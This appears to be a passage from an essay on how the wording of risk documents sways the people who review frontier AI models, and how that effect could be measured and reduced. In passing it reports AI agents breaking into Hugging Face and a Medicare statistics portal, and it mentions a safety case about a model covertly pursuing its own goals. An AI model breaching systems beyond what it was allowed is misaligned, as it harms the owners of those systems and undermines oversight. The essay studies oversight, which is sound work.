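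The researchers paired people who had read the same version, so neither partner could point out that the options sounded different in the other version. This resembles a committee whose members have all read the same submission. The study doesn't show what would happen if one member had read about lives saved and another about deaths.

### Defaults and decoys at two Polish regulators

Szkudlarek studied 107 officials at Poland's telecommunications regulator, 157 at its energy regulator and 102 people who don't work in regulation. The officials made hypothetical regulatory decisions, such as choosing between a certain benefit to consumers and an even chance of double the benefit or none:

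| Choice | Telecoms officials | Energy officials | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a certain gain over a gamble | 78.5% | 84.7% | 69.6% |
| Took a gamble over a certain loss | 74.8% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| Made no decision instead of an uncertain one | 55.1% | 35.0% | 16.7% |
| Changed their choice when the decoys changed | 75.7% | 77.7% | 70.6% |

In the first two rows, the officials were cautious with benefits and took risks to avoid losses, as prospect theory predicts. Although the questions resemble the disease problem, the results aren't evidence of equivalency framing, because one question was about real gains and the other about real losses, while the disease problem has the same outcomes in both versions. A reviewer might respond to wording in the same way, but only if the wording made them see the same outcome as a gain or as a loss.

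The percentages also need careful interpretation because Szkudlarek scored each effect as present or absent. He counted the decoy effect as present whenever a participant chose differently in two situations with different decoys. Someone picking at random would do that half the time, so 75.7% doesn't mean that decoys swayed three-quarters of the telecoms officials. Still, the officials' rates did not differ significantly from the other participants' rates, which suggests that regulatory experience gave little protection.

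The third row shows the largest difference between officials and other people. This fits the idea that a regulator's staff would rather leave things as they are than take responsibility for an uncertain outcome. But the two regulators were 20 points apart, so which organization people work for may matter about as much as whether they are regulators at all. By contrast, *Are public managers more risk averse?* found that public managers were no more cautious or attached to the status quo than private ones, and under some conditions may have been less so. Working for a government therefore won't necessarily make an AI regulator's staff prefer inaction.

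Szkudlarek also asked people to rate their competence in regulation. About 45% of the telecoms officials and 24% of the energy officials rated themselves above average but got factual questions about regulation wrong. None of the outsiders rated themselves above average. This could matter for framing, because a reviewer who overestimates their knowledge sees less reason to ask what a submission has left out.

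### What spin did to cancer specialists

The experiments described so far changed the wording of a question. In a 2014 randomized trial, Boutron and colleagues used summaries of real research, which are closer to what a reviewer of AI systems reads. They took the abstracts of 30 cancer trials and gave 300 clinicians either a version with spin or one without. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) summarize the results in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*.

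Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly substantial. The estimate is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the 0.26 that Piñon and Gambara found when they pooled studies of attribute framing. Specialists in cancer research therefore seem to have responded about as strongly as ordinary people do to similar changes in wording.

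The other ratings are more encouraging. Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous, so some may have noticed a problem. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article, and reading it might have corrected their first impression. An AI reviewer who doubts a summary and can open the test logs is in a better position than a doctor who reads only the abstract.

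Boutron and colleagues measured doctors' opinions but not what they went on to prescribe. Chiu and colleagues found little evidence on decisions in the wider literature. Nearly all of the 35 reports they reviewed counted how often spin occurs, and they considered only one to have looked at its effect on actual decisions. That report compared published trials of antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's own reviews. The FDA had judged the results negative or questionable for three trials that journals had published with spin. But FDA reviewers work from the companies' trial data, so this isn't evidence that they can resist spin in a published article.

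### Judging an AI system from a card or a report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting an AI system's impact assessment, a full report and a one-page card that covered the same topics more briefly. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read about two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes faces and a car park camera that reads number plates, one in a report and the other on a card. They then wrote an email for or against each system. The developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee.

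Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used:

| Group | Average grade with the report | Average grade with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

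The format strongly affected how well people argued, and the professionals gained at least as much from the card as the public did. Participants who rated their own expertise highly did no better than the rest. The card may have had a built-in advantage, because the graders gave high marks to emails that covered risks, benefits, data and protections. The card has a section for each of these, so a writer could do well by following the sections in order.

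Bogucka and colleagues measured the quality of the emails, the time people took, and how useful they found each document. They didn't measure what share of people recommended each system, so the results don't establish whether the card made people more willing to approve one, though it could have. The designers thought that public discussion of AI focuses on risks and overlooks benefits, so they placed the benefits prominently beside the risks. That choice is reasonable, but it is still emphasis framing. Some participants also suspected that the card was too simple, including a developer who thought "there may be something missing in the big picture".

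This experiment is closer to AI oversight than the others because participants judged AI systems from documents. But the compliance experts were people in legal jobs who had signed up for paid online studies, and they spent less than ten minutes on each system. The systems were also much less dangerous than a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in a browser.

### Language models as reviewers

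Developers have begun to use language models to review their own risk documents, as Anthropic did with its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model can read a long system card in full without getting tired, but the wording may still affect its assessment.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' advice on moral dilemmas with people's answers to the same questions. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question, while people's answers did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether a company should release a system and when asked whether it should hold the system back. The models were also more biased than people towards doing nothing, which would favour whatever option a submission treats as the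 default.

These models dated from 2024 or earlier and were responding to short dilemmas. Newer models may not have the same biases, and a long technical document gives a model much more information than the wording of one question. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of a draft as a neutral check, especially when the company that wrote the draft also chose the question.

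### How much carries over to AI oversight

None of these experiments tested the people who review frontier AI models, and the most thorough of those reviewers work very differently from the participants. An outside assessor such as METR can spend weeks on a report, ask the developer questions and run its own tests. In its review of Anthropic's employee survey, METR also checked how the company had worded the questions, something a participant in an online experiment cannot do.

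Time and data should help most with the factual parts of a review. A reviewer who has the logs can check whether a summary left out the worst result. The weak evidence from the DfID economists fits this, because discussion seemed to help with questions that had a right answer.

Data can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could agree that a model's safeguards let through 10,000 harmful requests a year and still disagree about whether to release the model. If Banuri and colleagues are right about why discussion didn't reduce the effect of framing, wording would still influence this judgment after the reviewers had checked every figure. I would be more confident of that if someone had tested it on people who had studied a real case at length.

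Many oversight decisions also resemble the experiments more closely than METR's reviews do. Staff who apply OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, for instance, have little time to investigate. A director who reads a summary and a recommendation before a board meeting is in a similar position to a doctor who reads an abstract. These staff and directors often have more power to stop a release than the assessors who study the data.

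Accountability might protect professional reviewers from framing effects, because they know, unlike survey participants, that they may have to defend a decision after an accident. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on this and concluded that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. It works best when people don't know what their audience wants to hear and expect questions about how they reached the decision, not just how it turned out. An outside assessor who will publish their reasoning roughly meets these conditions, but a committee inside a company usually fails the first because it knows that the CEO would like to release the model.

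Research on political framing gives another reason to expect smaller effects in practice. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments and found that framing had a moderate effect on people's political attitudes but hardly any on their behaviour. The effect also shrank when people heard competing frames. The gap between attitude and behaviour may be narrower for reviewers than for the citizens in these experiments, because giving an opinion on a submission is a large part of a reviewer's job. Reviewers also see few competing frames when the developer writes the only document.

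Even a small effect could matter in a close decision. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and each member is equally likely to vote for or against release. A favourable summary that shifts each member by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as spin shifted the cancer specialists, would raise each member's chance of voting for release from 50% to 60%. If they vote independently, the committee's chance of approving the release rises from 50% to 68%. With nine members it would rise further, to 73%, because the summary pushes all of them in the same direction. But if the evidence were bad enough that each member had only a 5% chance of voting for release, the same summary would leave the five-member committee's chance of approving it below 1%.

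## How to measure the effect in AI oversight

Researchers could repeat the framing experiments done with officials and doctors, this time with the people who review frontier AI models. They would give reviewers the same facts framed in different ways and compare the decisions. The main difficulties are that few people are qualified to take part and that nobody can say for certain which decision was right.

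### An experiment with one system card

The researchers start with a real system card and cut it to about ten pages, which a reviewer can read carefully in an hour. They change the names of the model and its developer, because anyone who recognized the model would know whether the developer had released it. Then they write pairs of versions that differ in a single feature:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
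|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Safeguards block 99.5% of harmful requests" | "Safeguards let through 0.5% of harmful requests" |
| Baseline | The summary compares the model with its best competitor, and an appendix compares it with no AI | The two comparisons swap places |
| Order | The best test result comes first | The worst test result comes first |
| Option set | Release in 2 weeks or in 10 weeks | The same two plans and a decoy |

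The last pair uses a decoy because a good extra option would give reviewers a legitimate reason to change their choices. For example, if the researchers added limited access to the list and fewer reviewers chose full release, that wouldn't be a framing effect.

Changing one feature at a time lets researchers identify the cause of any difference. In the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, the one-page card differed from the full report in length, layout, colour and style, so the results can't show which of these helped people write better emails.

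Before the experiment, independent readers check that all versions of the text convey the same facts. Each reader sees one version and answers questions such as how many harmful requests get through in a year. If people who read different versions give different answers, the researchers rewrite the text. This check would catch misreadings like the one David Mandel suspected in the disease problem.

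A computer then assigns reviewers to versions at random, separately for regulators and company staff, so that each version gets a similar mix of the two. Each reviewer works alone and chooses to approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it. They also write down any conditions and anything they would want to ask the developer before deciding.

The conditions reviewers set and the questions they ask could reveal a framing effect that is not visible in the approval rate. Two groups might approve equally often, but the group that read about requests getting through might demand more monitoring. A reviewer who reads "99.5% blocked" and asks how many requests there were is already considering more than the wording. Researchers can prepare answers in advance, including test logs, and record who asks for them, which would help show whether access to the data weakens the effect.

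The people who sort the conditions and questions into categories shouldn't know which version each reviewer read. The two graders in Bogucka and colleagues' study worked this way. They agreed on 85% of the ratings and settled the rest in discussion.

The researchers should also announce their main outcome in advance, as medical researchers do. If they made ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if framing had no effect.

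### How many reviewers it takes

To compare two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, the researchers need roughly this many reviewers for each version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of finding a difference of the expected size if one exists.

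If 50% of reviewers would approve one version and 65% the other, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or 167 after rounding up. The table gives the numbers for gaps of several sizes:

| Approval rates | Where a gap like this comes from | Reviewers per version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 34% | World Bank staff on the disease problem | 20 | 40 |
| 63% and 41% | The average of later studies of the disease problem | 78 | 156 |
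| 65% and 50% | An invented, moderate effect | 167 | 334 |
| 60% and 50% | A shift as large as the one that spin caused in cancer specialists' ratings | 385 | 770 |

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 170 instead of 167 and 22 instead of 20.

Only the largest of these effects would be easy to detect, because few people do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU unit with powers over frontier models had 36 staff. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies, which makes a total of 74 even if the two groups don't overlap.

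If all 36 members of the unit took part, 18 for each version, the experiment would have 80% power only for a gap of about 42 percentage points. If the true gap were 15 points, the experiment would detect it about 15% of the time. Any significant result would then exaggerate the effect, because a gap has to reach about 32 points to be significant in groups this small. A null result would be almost uninformative, and a positive one would need repeating.

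A thorough review also takes a long time. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months, on a single safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. An experiment with 334 reviews of this depth would take about 111 person-years. Researchers will therefore have to use short documents, and the results will apply best to people who decide quickly, such as directors before a board meeting.

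A study of how committees decide after discussion needs more people than a study of individual reviewers, because researchers have to count each committee as one reviewer. Detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 65% would then take 334 committees, or 1,670 people in committees of five.

A study can use fewer reviewers if it asks them for a rating, such as confidence in the release from 0 to 10, as well as a decision. Detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the rating takes about 252 reviewers per version, compared with 385 for the matching shift in approval. However, framing may change ratings without changing decisions, as happened with food labels.

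### Getting more from each reviewer

In a crossover experiment, each reviewer judges two systems. Half see block rates for system A and leak rates for system B, and the other half see the reverse. Each reviewer makes a decision under both framings, so 167 reviewers provide as many decisions as 334 who judge one system each. The number needed falls further because a strict reviewer tends to be strict about both systems. If the correlation between a person's two decisions is 0.5, about 84 reviewers are enough.

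The first document may change how people read the second. Someone who has just seen a leak rate may convert the next block rate into a leak rate, which would make the framing effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can leave a few weeks between the documents, or check whether the effect is just as large when they compare only the documents people read first. But with 84 reviewers, that comparison has only 42 people for each version.

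Researchers could instead give each reviewer many vignettes, or short case descriptions. If the 36 EU staff each judged 20 vignettes, the researchers would have 360 decisions for each version. That is more than twice the 167 needed, though it isn't as good as having 360 separate reviewers, because extra answers from one person don't show how other people would decide. This would matter less if the researchers only wanted to learn about that unit, since everyone in it would have taken part.

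People judging 20 cases may also get tired, or notice that only the wording changes and deliberately answer consistently. A one-paragraph vignette is a poor substitute for a system card, but a reasonable one for a security alert that staff must judge within 30 minutes.

A third design tests several features together. Researchers can combine two wordings, two baselines and two orders into eight versions and assign each reviewer to one. They compare everyone who saw a block rate with everyone who saw a leak rate, then regroup the same people by baseline and by order. This takes 334 reviewers instead of the 1,002 needed for three separate experiments. But wording might matter only when the worst result comes first, and an average over all eight versions would partly hide that. Detecting this kind of combined effect takes about four times as many people, even if it is as large as the effect of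 a single feature.

### Which decision was right?

If 65% of reviewers approve one version and 50% approve the other, the wording has changed some decisions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made them better or worse. A regulator choosing whether to require block rates or leak rates in every submission needs to know this, and more data on approval rates won't show it.

The easiest way around the problem is to test whether decisions are consistent rather than correct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps people score bids for contracts. No bid had a provably correct score, so the evaluation used 200 invented bids to compare how often the AI agreed with human reviewers and how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

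Consistency is useful evidence, because two truthful versions of the same facts shouldn't lead to different release decisions. But it isn't enough, since a committee that approves everything is consistent. People who have all read the same one-sided summary may also agree closely because they are missing the same information.

Researchers can come closer to a correct answer by using past cases with known outcomes. Business schools have long taught a disguised version of the Challenger decision, in which students decide whether to race a car on a cold day despite its history of engine failures. Researchers could word the evidence in two ways and see which version leads more people to decide not to race. They would also have to include cases that ended well, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

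Outcomes are also a crude guide to whether a decision was good. All four of the shuttle's earlier cold-weather flights landed safely despite damaged seals, so those launches were correct if judged by outcome alone. There are few suitable AI cases so far, and when a developer cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

The third approach is to plant a flaw that any good reviewer should object to. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing whether decision-makers can find a deliberate error in a safety case. They worry that fast schedules and AI-written documents let a company produce a safety case that looks good but that nobody there really understands. Their tests would therefore check whether the decision-maker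 can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They had designed the tests by August 2026, but nobody had taken them.

A framing experiment could use the same idea. The researchers might give a block rate of 99.5% in the summary but include a log in the appendix that works out at 95%. They would put this flaw in both versions, change only the order of the results, and count how many reviewers find it. Some reviewers should get a copy without the flaw, so that the researchers can also count false alarms. This would measure how framing affects fact-checking, but not how it affects judgements about acceptable risk, where professionals seem to be most vulnerable.

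### Three false estimates in a risk model

Researchers at the organization SaferAI have tried planting errors on a very small scale. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, described a way to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks by breaking each attack into steps. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities in one of their models, which described a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They had falsified three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match:

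| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | The expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's systems | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining higher-level access | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for attackers |

The expert objected to all three. He argued against the 25% estimate in some detail, pointing out that audit logs don't stop an attacker unless somebody reads them or sets up alerts. Because his views were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones, the researchers concluded that their review process worked as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

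That conclusion is sound for two of the three steps. For the step about higher-level access, he wrote only that the estimate felt a little high. He could have meant 85%, which is closer to the false 90% than to the original 70%.

The researchers had also warned him that the model might contain false values, so he was probably more alert than an ordinary reviewer. It is hard to judge how well he did because they didn't publish his comments on the other nine estimates. A reviewer choosing estimates at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of catching all three false ones by objecting to three of the 12, a 1 in 11 chance by objecting to six, and would always catch them by objecting to all 12.

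Even without those doubts, one expert catching three errors is weak evidence. A person who notices only 37% of false estimates would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't show how other experts would do, or how this expert would do with errors smaller than the 20 to 65 percentage points the researchers introduced.

The experiment is relevant to framing because the researchers changed the reasons as well as the numbers. In the original text, they reported that 6% of one security company's alerts were for suspicious scripts and cited evidence that about half of companies had certain protective tools. In the false version, they wrote "only 6%", presented the figure as a sign that such attacks are hard to spot, and dropped the evidence about the tools. The expert still thought the estimate was too high. A larger study could keep the numbers accurate and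 change only the reasons, with several dozen experts and a record of every comment.

### Evidence from real decisions

Researchers can also study decisions that companies and regulators have already made. This avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but without random assignment, researchers can't rule out explanations other than the framing.

The simplest method is to compare successive documents. A researcher could note which baseline each summary used in a developer's last ten system cards, which result came first and how outsiders reacted. But the model changes along with the card. If reviewers were more relaxed about a card that led with good results, the model may have been safer. Comparing two versions of the same card doesn't always solve this. When Anthropic revised its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, it had also changed one of the safeguards.

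A second method is to compare what a company told internal and public readers about the same model, much as Turner and colleagues did with the two records of antidepressant trials. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, could compare its unredacted and public risk reports. A company may leave a weakness out of the public version to make the model look safer or to avoid helping attackers, and the two documents would look the same either way. Comparing only results that pose no security risk would help separate these motives. If a company consistently published the good results and withheld the bad ones, security would be a poor explanation for the omissions.

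The third method, decision tracing, follows one submission through meeting minutes and reviewers' questions. If a developer put a result in an appendix and nobody at the meeting mentioned it, its placement may have affected the decision. Congressional investigators used internal documents in this way to reconstruct what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS.

Minutes can misstate the reasons for a decision, because people write them afterward and often with later readers in mind. A committee that approved a model because the summary sounded reassuring will probably record better reasons. Outsiders may not know which documents influenced the decision. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

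Regulators' questions are better evidence of what a reader noticed at the time. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. A researcher who had the requests could check whether officials asked mainly about topics the developers had put first. But the Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests. Officials would also probably have asked about security whatever the developers had emphasized, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

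### Language models as stand-in reviewers

Researchers could use language models to simulate as many reviewers as their budget allows, but the models don't reliably respond as people do. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which different models gave significantly different answers to the same instructions. Only one model reproduced the expected pattern, in which economists respond less to framing than laypeople do. A study of AI safety reviewers would need to capture this difference between experts and others accurately.

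Murray and colleagues had somewhat better results when they used a model to play five cybersecurity experts, each with a detailed background. The model's estimates of how much AI would help attackers closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts they compared it with. This doesn't show which group a particular regulator would resemble.

Running a model 385 times isn't the same as recruiting 385 reviewers, because all the answers come from one system with one set of biases. The disease problem is also probably in the model's training data, so the model may repeat the famous result instead of responding to the wording.

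Models are more useful for improving an experiment before people take part, as *UnexpectedParrots* does. In a framing study, a model could read both versions of a document and list every claim that appears in only one. That could keep researchers from wasting 334 scarce reviewers on documents whose facts don't match. If a company uses a model to review its own risk documents, testing that model is worthwhile in itself, because the model is an actual reviewer.

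### Consent from real reviewers

Reviewers should consent to take part, but if they know exactly what the study is about, they will watch for it. The usual compromise is to tell them they are in a study of how reviewers use documents, keep the comparison of framings secret until the end, and then explain it and let them withdraw their answers. For planted errors, reviewers could agree in advance to receive some practice submissions containing an error over the coming year, without being told which ones.

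Staff also need protection from their employer. The head of a regulator might want to know which officials are easily swayed. In a unit of 36 people, a job title and years of experience could identify someone, so an outside team should hold the individual answers and report only group results.

Nobody should plant an error in a live submission, because a reviewer who missed it might approve a dangerous model. In the EU, the Commission could also fine the developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Researchers could instead compare two truthful versions. A committee could agree to have half its members read block rates and the other half read leak rates, with everyone recording a provisional decision. Each member would then read the other version before the real vote. This would measure the effect with real reviewers on a real case.

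## Remedies and what is known about whether they work

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what AI developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a code of practice. These rules set a minimum and leave most choices about framing to the developer. Developers, reviewers and outsiders can do more voluntarily, though few of these remedies have good evidence to support them.

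### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can do all this in a system card.

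New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In March 2026, the governor signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for "standardized" disclosures in its findings but sets no standard form for a risk summary. A new state office may add reporting requirements, so it could still introduce such a form.

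Illinois set one rule about form when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A researcher could then collect every developer's figures automatically. But the law doesn't specify which figures to report, so two developers could publish machine-readable files that have no measurement in common.

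Developers who sign the EU code normally send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They must explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that justification, and how they decided to proceed. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling is a small but useful protection against framing, because developers can't choose the most flattering examples.

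| Law or code | Format of the risk summary | Baseline for reporting risk | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not fixed | Not fixed | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| New York | Not fixed, but a state office may add rules | Not fixed | Same as California |
| Illinois | Machine-readable | Not fixed | Same as California |
| EU code | Required contents but no fixed layout | Not fixed, though a "similarly safe or safer" model can reduce the developer's duties | The EU's AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests |

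None of the four requires a developer to describe the alternatives to releasing the model.

The states use a partial baseline to define which risks count. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All three states exclude information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's model. This exclusion resembles the pre-AI baseline that Alaga and Chen describe, but it applies only to information and doesn't require anyone to report how the risk compares with having no AI.

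The legal definition also covers smaller harms than OpenAI's main framework, which counts harm as severe only if it reaches thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, the law could cover a risk of 200 deaths, which could be too small for the company's framework.

The states come closest to a template in their incident-reporting rules. A report in New York or Illinois must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. They also report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox.

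### True statements that mislead

The three states ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but none defines "misleading". A developer that gave a block rate without the leak rate would almost certainly not be liable, because readers can calculate one from the other. Liability is less clear if a developer reports only a 7% increase over the best competing model when novices do three times as well as they would without AI. A prosecutor could call that a half-truth, but the developer might successfully argue that it followed common practice in good faith.

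Legislators weakened the bans while drafting them. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, changes to the state's bill added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the full rules cover. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

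New York's original act, as the National Law Review described it, barred developers from knowingly making false or misleading "statements or omissions" in their documents. The March replacement dropped the word "omissions", which probably makes it harder to punish a developer for leaving out a bad result. It also dropped "knowingly", which makes some misleading statements easier to punish because the state no longer has to prove that the developer knew they were misleading. The EU can fine a company for an incomplete answer, but only after officials have formally asked for the information.

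A ban on misleading statements may encourage companies to stay silent. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since they can't be fined for something they never said. Large developers must still report their assessments and results in the required summaries, which limits this effect. But they can keep the summaries short, and their employees may become more cautious in interviews and blog posts.

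CNA noted that the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) power over deceptive claims could extend to companies that conceal known security weaknesses or other dangers. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC has not announced any findings about how the companies presented their test results. Because the FTC's power concerns deception of consumers, it probably fits a public system card better than a paper that managers write for their own board.

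### Who checks the disclosures

California's approach depends on someone checking what companies disclose. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, assessed it in a November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The report explains that under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also lists choices the state still has to make, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be.

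Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, usually every three months, but they write those summaries themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

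Regulators can challenge a developer's account when it leaves too much out. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, the attack had been widely publicized, so officials already had strong reason to ask questions.

### How much testing the remedies have had

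No published study appears to have tested a remedy for framing on the people who review frontier AI models. The table sorts the remedies by the closest evidence from elsewhere:

| Evidence | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Tested on decisions in other settings | Stating figures both ways; outside audits |
| Tested only on comprehension, accuracy or reporting | Templates and clearer number formats; decision rules fixed in advance; adversarial review; software that detects spin |
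| Not tested | Two baselines side by side; lists of omissions; reading raw results first; drafting options independently; embedded evaluators |

A remedy in the last row could still be worth using, since several require almost no resources. But a regulator that required one would be relying on common sense rather than evidence.

### What the author can do

A template gives a writer fewer ways to present the same results truthfully. In *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts and condensed it into a three-page template. Under the standard, developers would describe what each test measures, how they ran it, what they compared the model with, and how the results informed their decisions.

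The most impressive results for checklists come from hospitals. OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* cites a study of six Dutch hospitals in which death rates fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff used checklists. Those checklists guided surgical teams' actions, so the result may not apply to reporting templates, which guide what an author writes. The OECD acknowledges that researchers have done little to evaluate checklists in government policy work. The closest test in AI, of the one-page card, measured the quality of people's arguments but not of their decisions.

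Three pages add little work for a company that already publishes 319-page system cards. The bigger weakness is that a developer can fill in every box with the least informative truthful answer. The OECD recommends having one person check another's work, because people comply less when they check their own.

**Clearer numbers.** A template can also specify how to write figures. In 2019 a behavioural research unit in the Australian state of Victoria gave public servants an invented study of bicycle helmet laws, using the same four numbers as the skin cream problem that Banuri and colleagues gave to development officials. People tended to misread the results when the findings conflicted with their views on helmets. Significantly more people read the table correctly when it gave percentages (about 75% against 84%) instead of counts. This only shows an effect on comprehension, but a reviewer who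 misreads a table is unlikely to make a good decision from it.

The OECD suggests reporting a change by giving the starting point, the relative change and the difference in percentage points, as in "a 50% increase (from 10% to 15%, or 5 percentage points)". A developer could extend this format to two baselines by giving its model's success rate alongside the rates without AI and with the best competing model.

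The extra comparison requires another group of volunteers, which is expensive, though a developer could use the same no-AI group for several models. A developer can also manipulate the comparison by giving the no-AI group unusually good coaching. If 20 in 1,000 of those novices then succeeded, instead of the 10 in the earlier example, the model would seem to multiply the success rate by 1.5 instead of 3. A standard would therefore have to specify how much time and help the no-AI group gets.

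A submission could state figures both ways, for example by reporting that safeguards "block 99.5% of harmful requests and let 0.5% through". In experiments by DeKay and Dou, complete descriptions reduced the framing effect but didn't remove it. These results suggest that the OECD goes too far in claiming that presenting gains and losses together neutralizes framing. The OECD cites no trial to support the claim.

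Stating the same fact in both positive and negative terms is easy to get wrong, as one of the OECD's own examples shows. The OECD recommends writing that a policy will eliminate 1,000 jobs but create 2,000. That is good advice for reporting costs and benefits, but the jobs lost and the jobs created are different facts, while a block rate and a leak rate describe the same one.

Stating figures both ways adds only a few words. A developer could undermine it by putting the more favorable figure in a heading, or by giving both percentages without the number of requests. It also doesn't help when a result is left out of the document.

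One remedy is to require developers to list what they left out of a document, and the state laws contain a limited version of it. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. But this rule covers only redactions, so it doesn't apply to a bad result that the developer never put in the document.

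A fuller list would name every test the developer ran and give either the location of its result or the reason the result is missing. Readers of a system card could then compare the tests run with the results reported, as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. Producing the list would take little extra work, because testers presumably keep records already. Developers could game it by combining ten failures into one entry called "exploratory testing" or by hiding them among hundreds of trivial checks. Registering tests before running them would make both harder.

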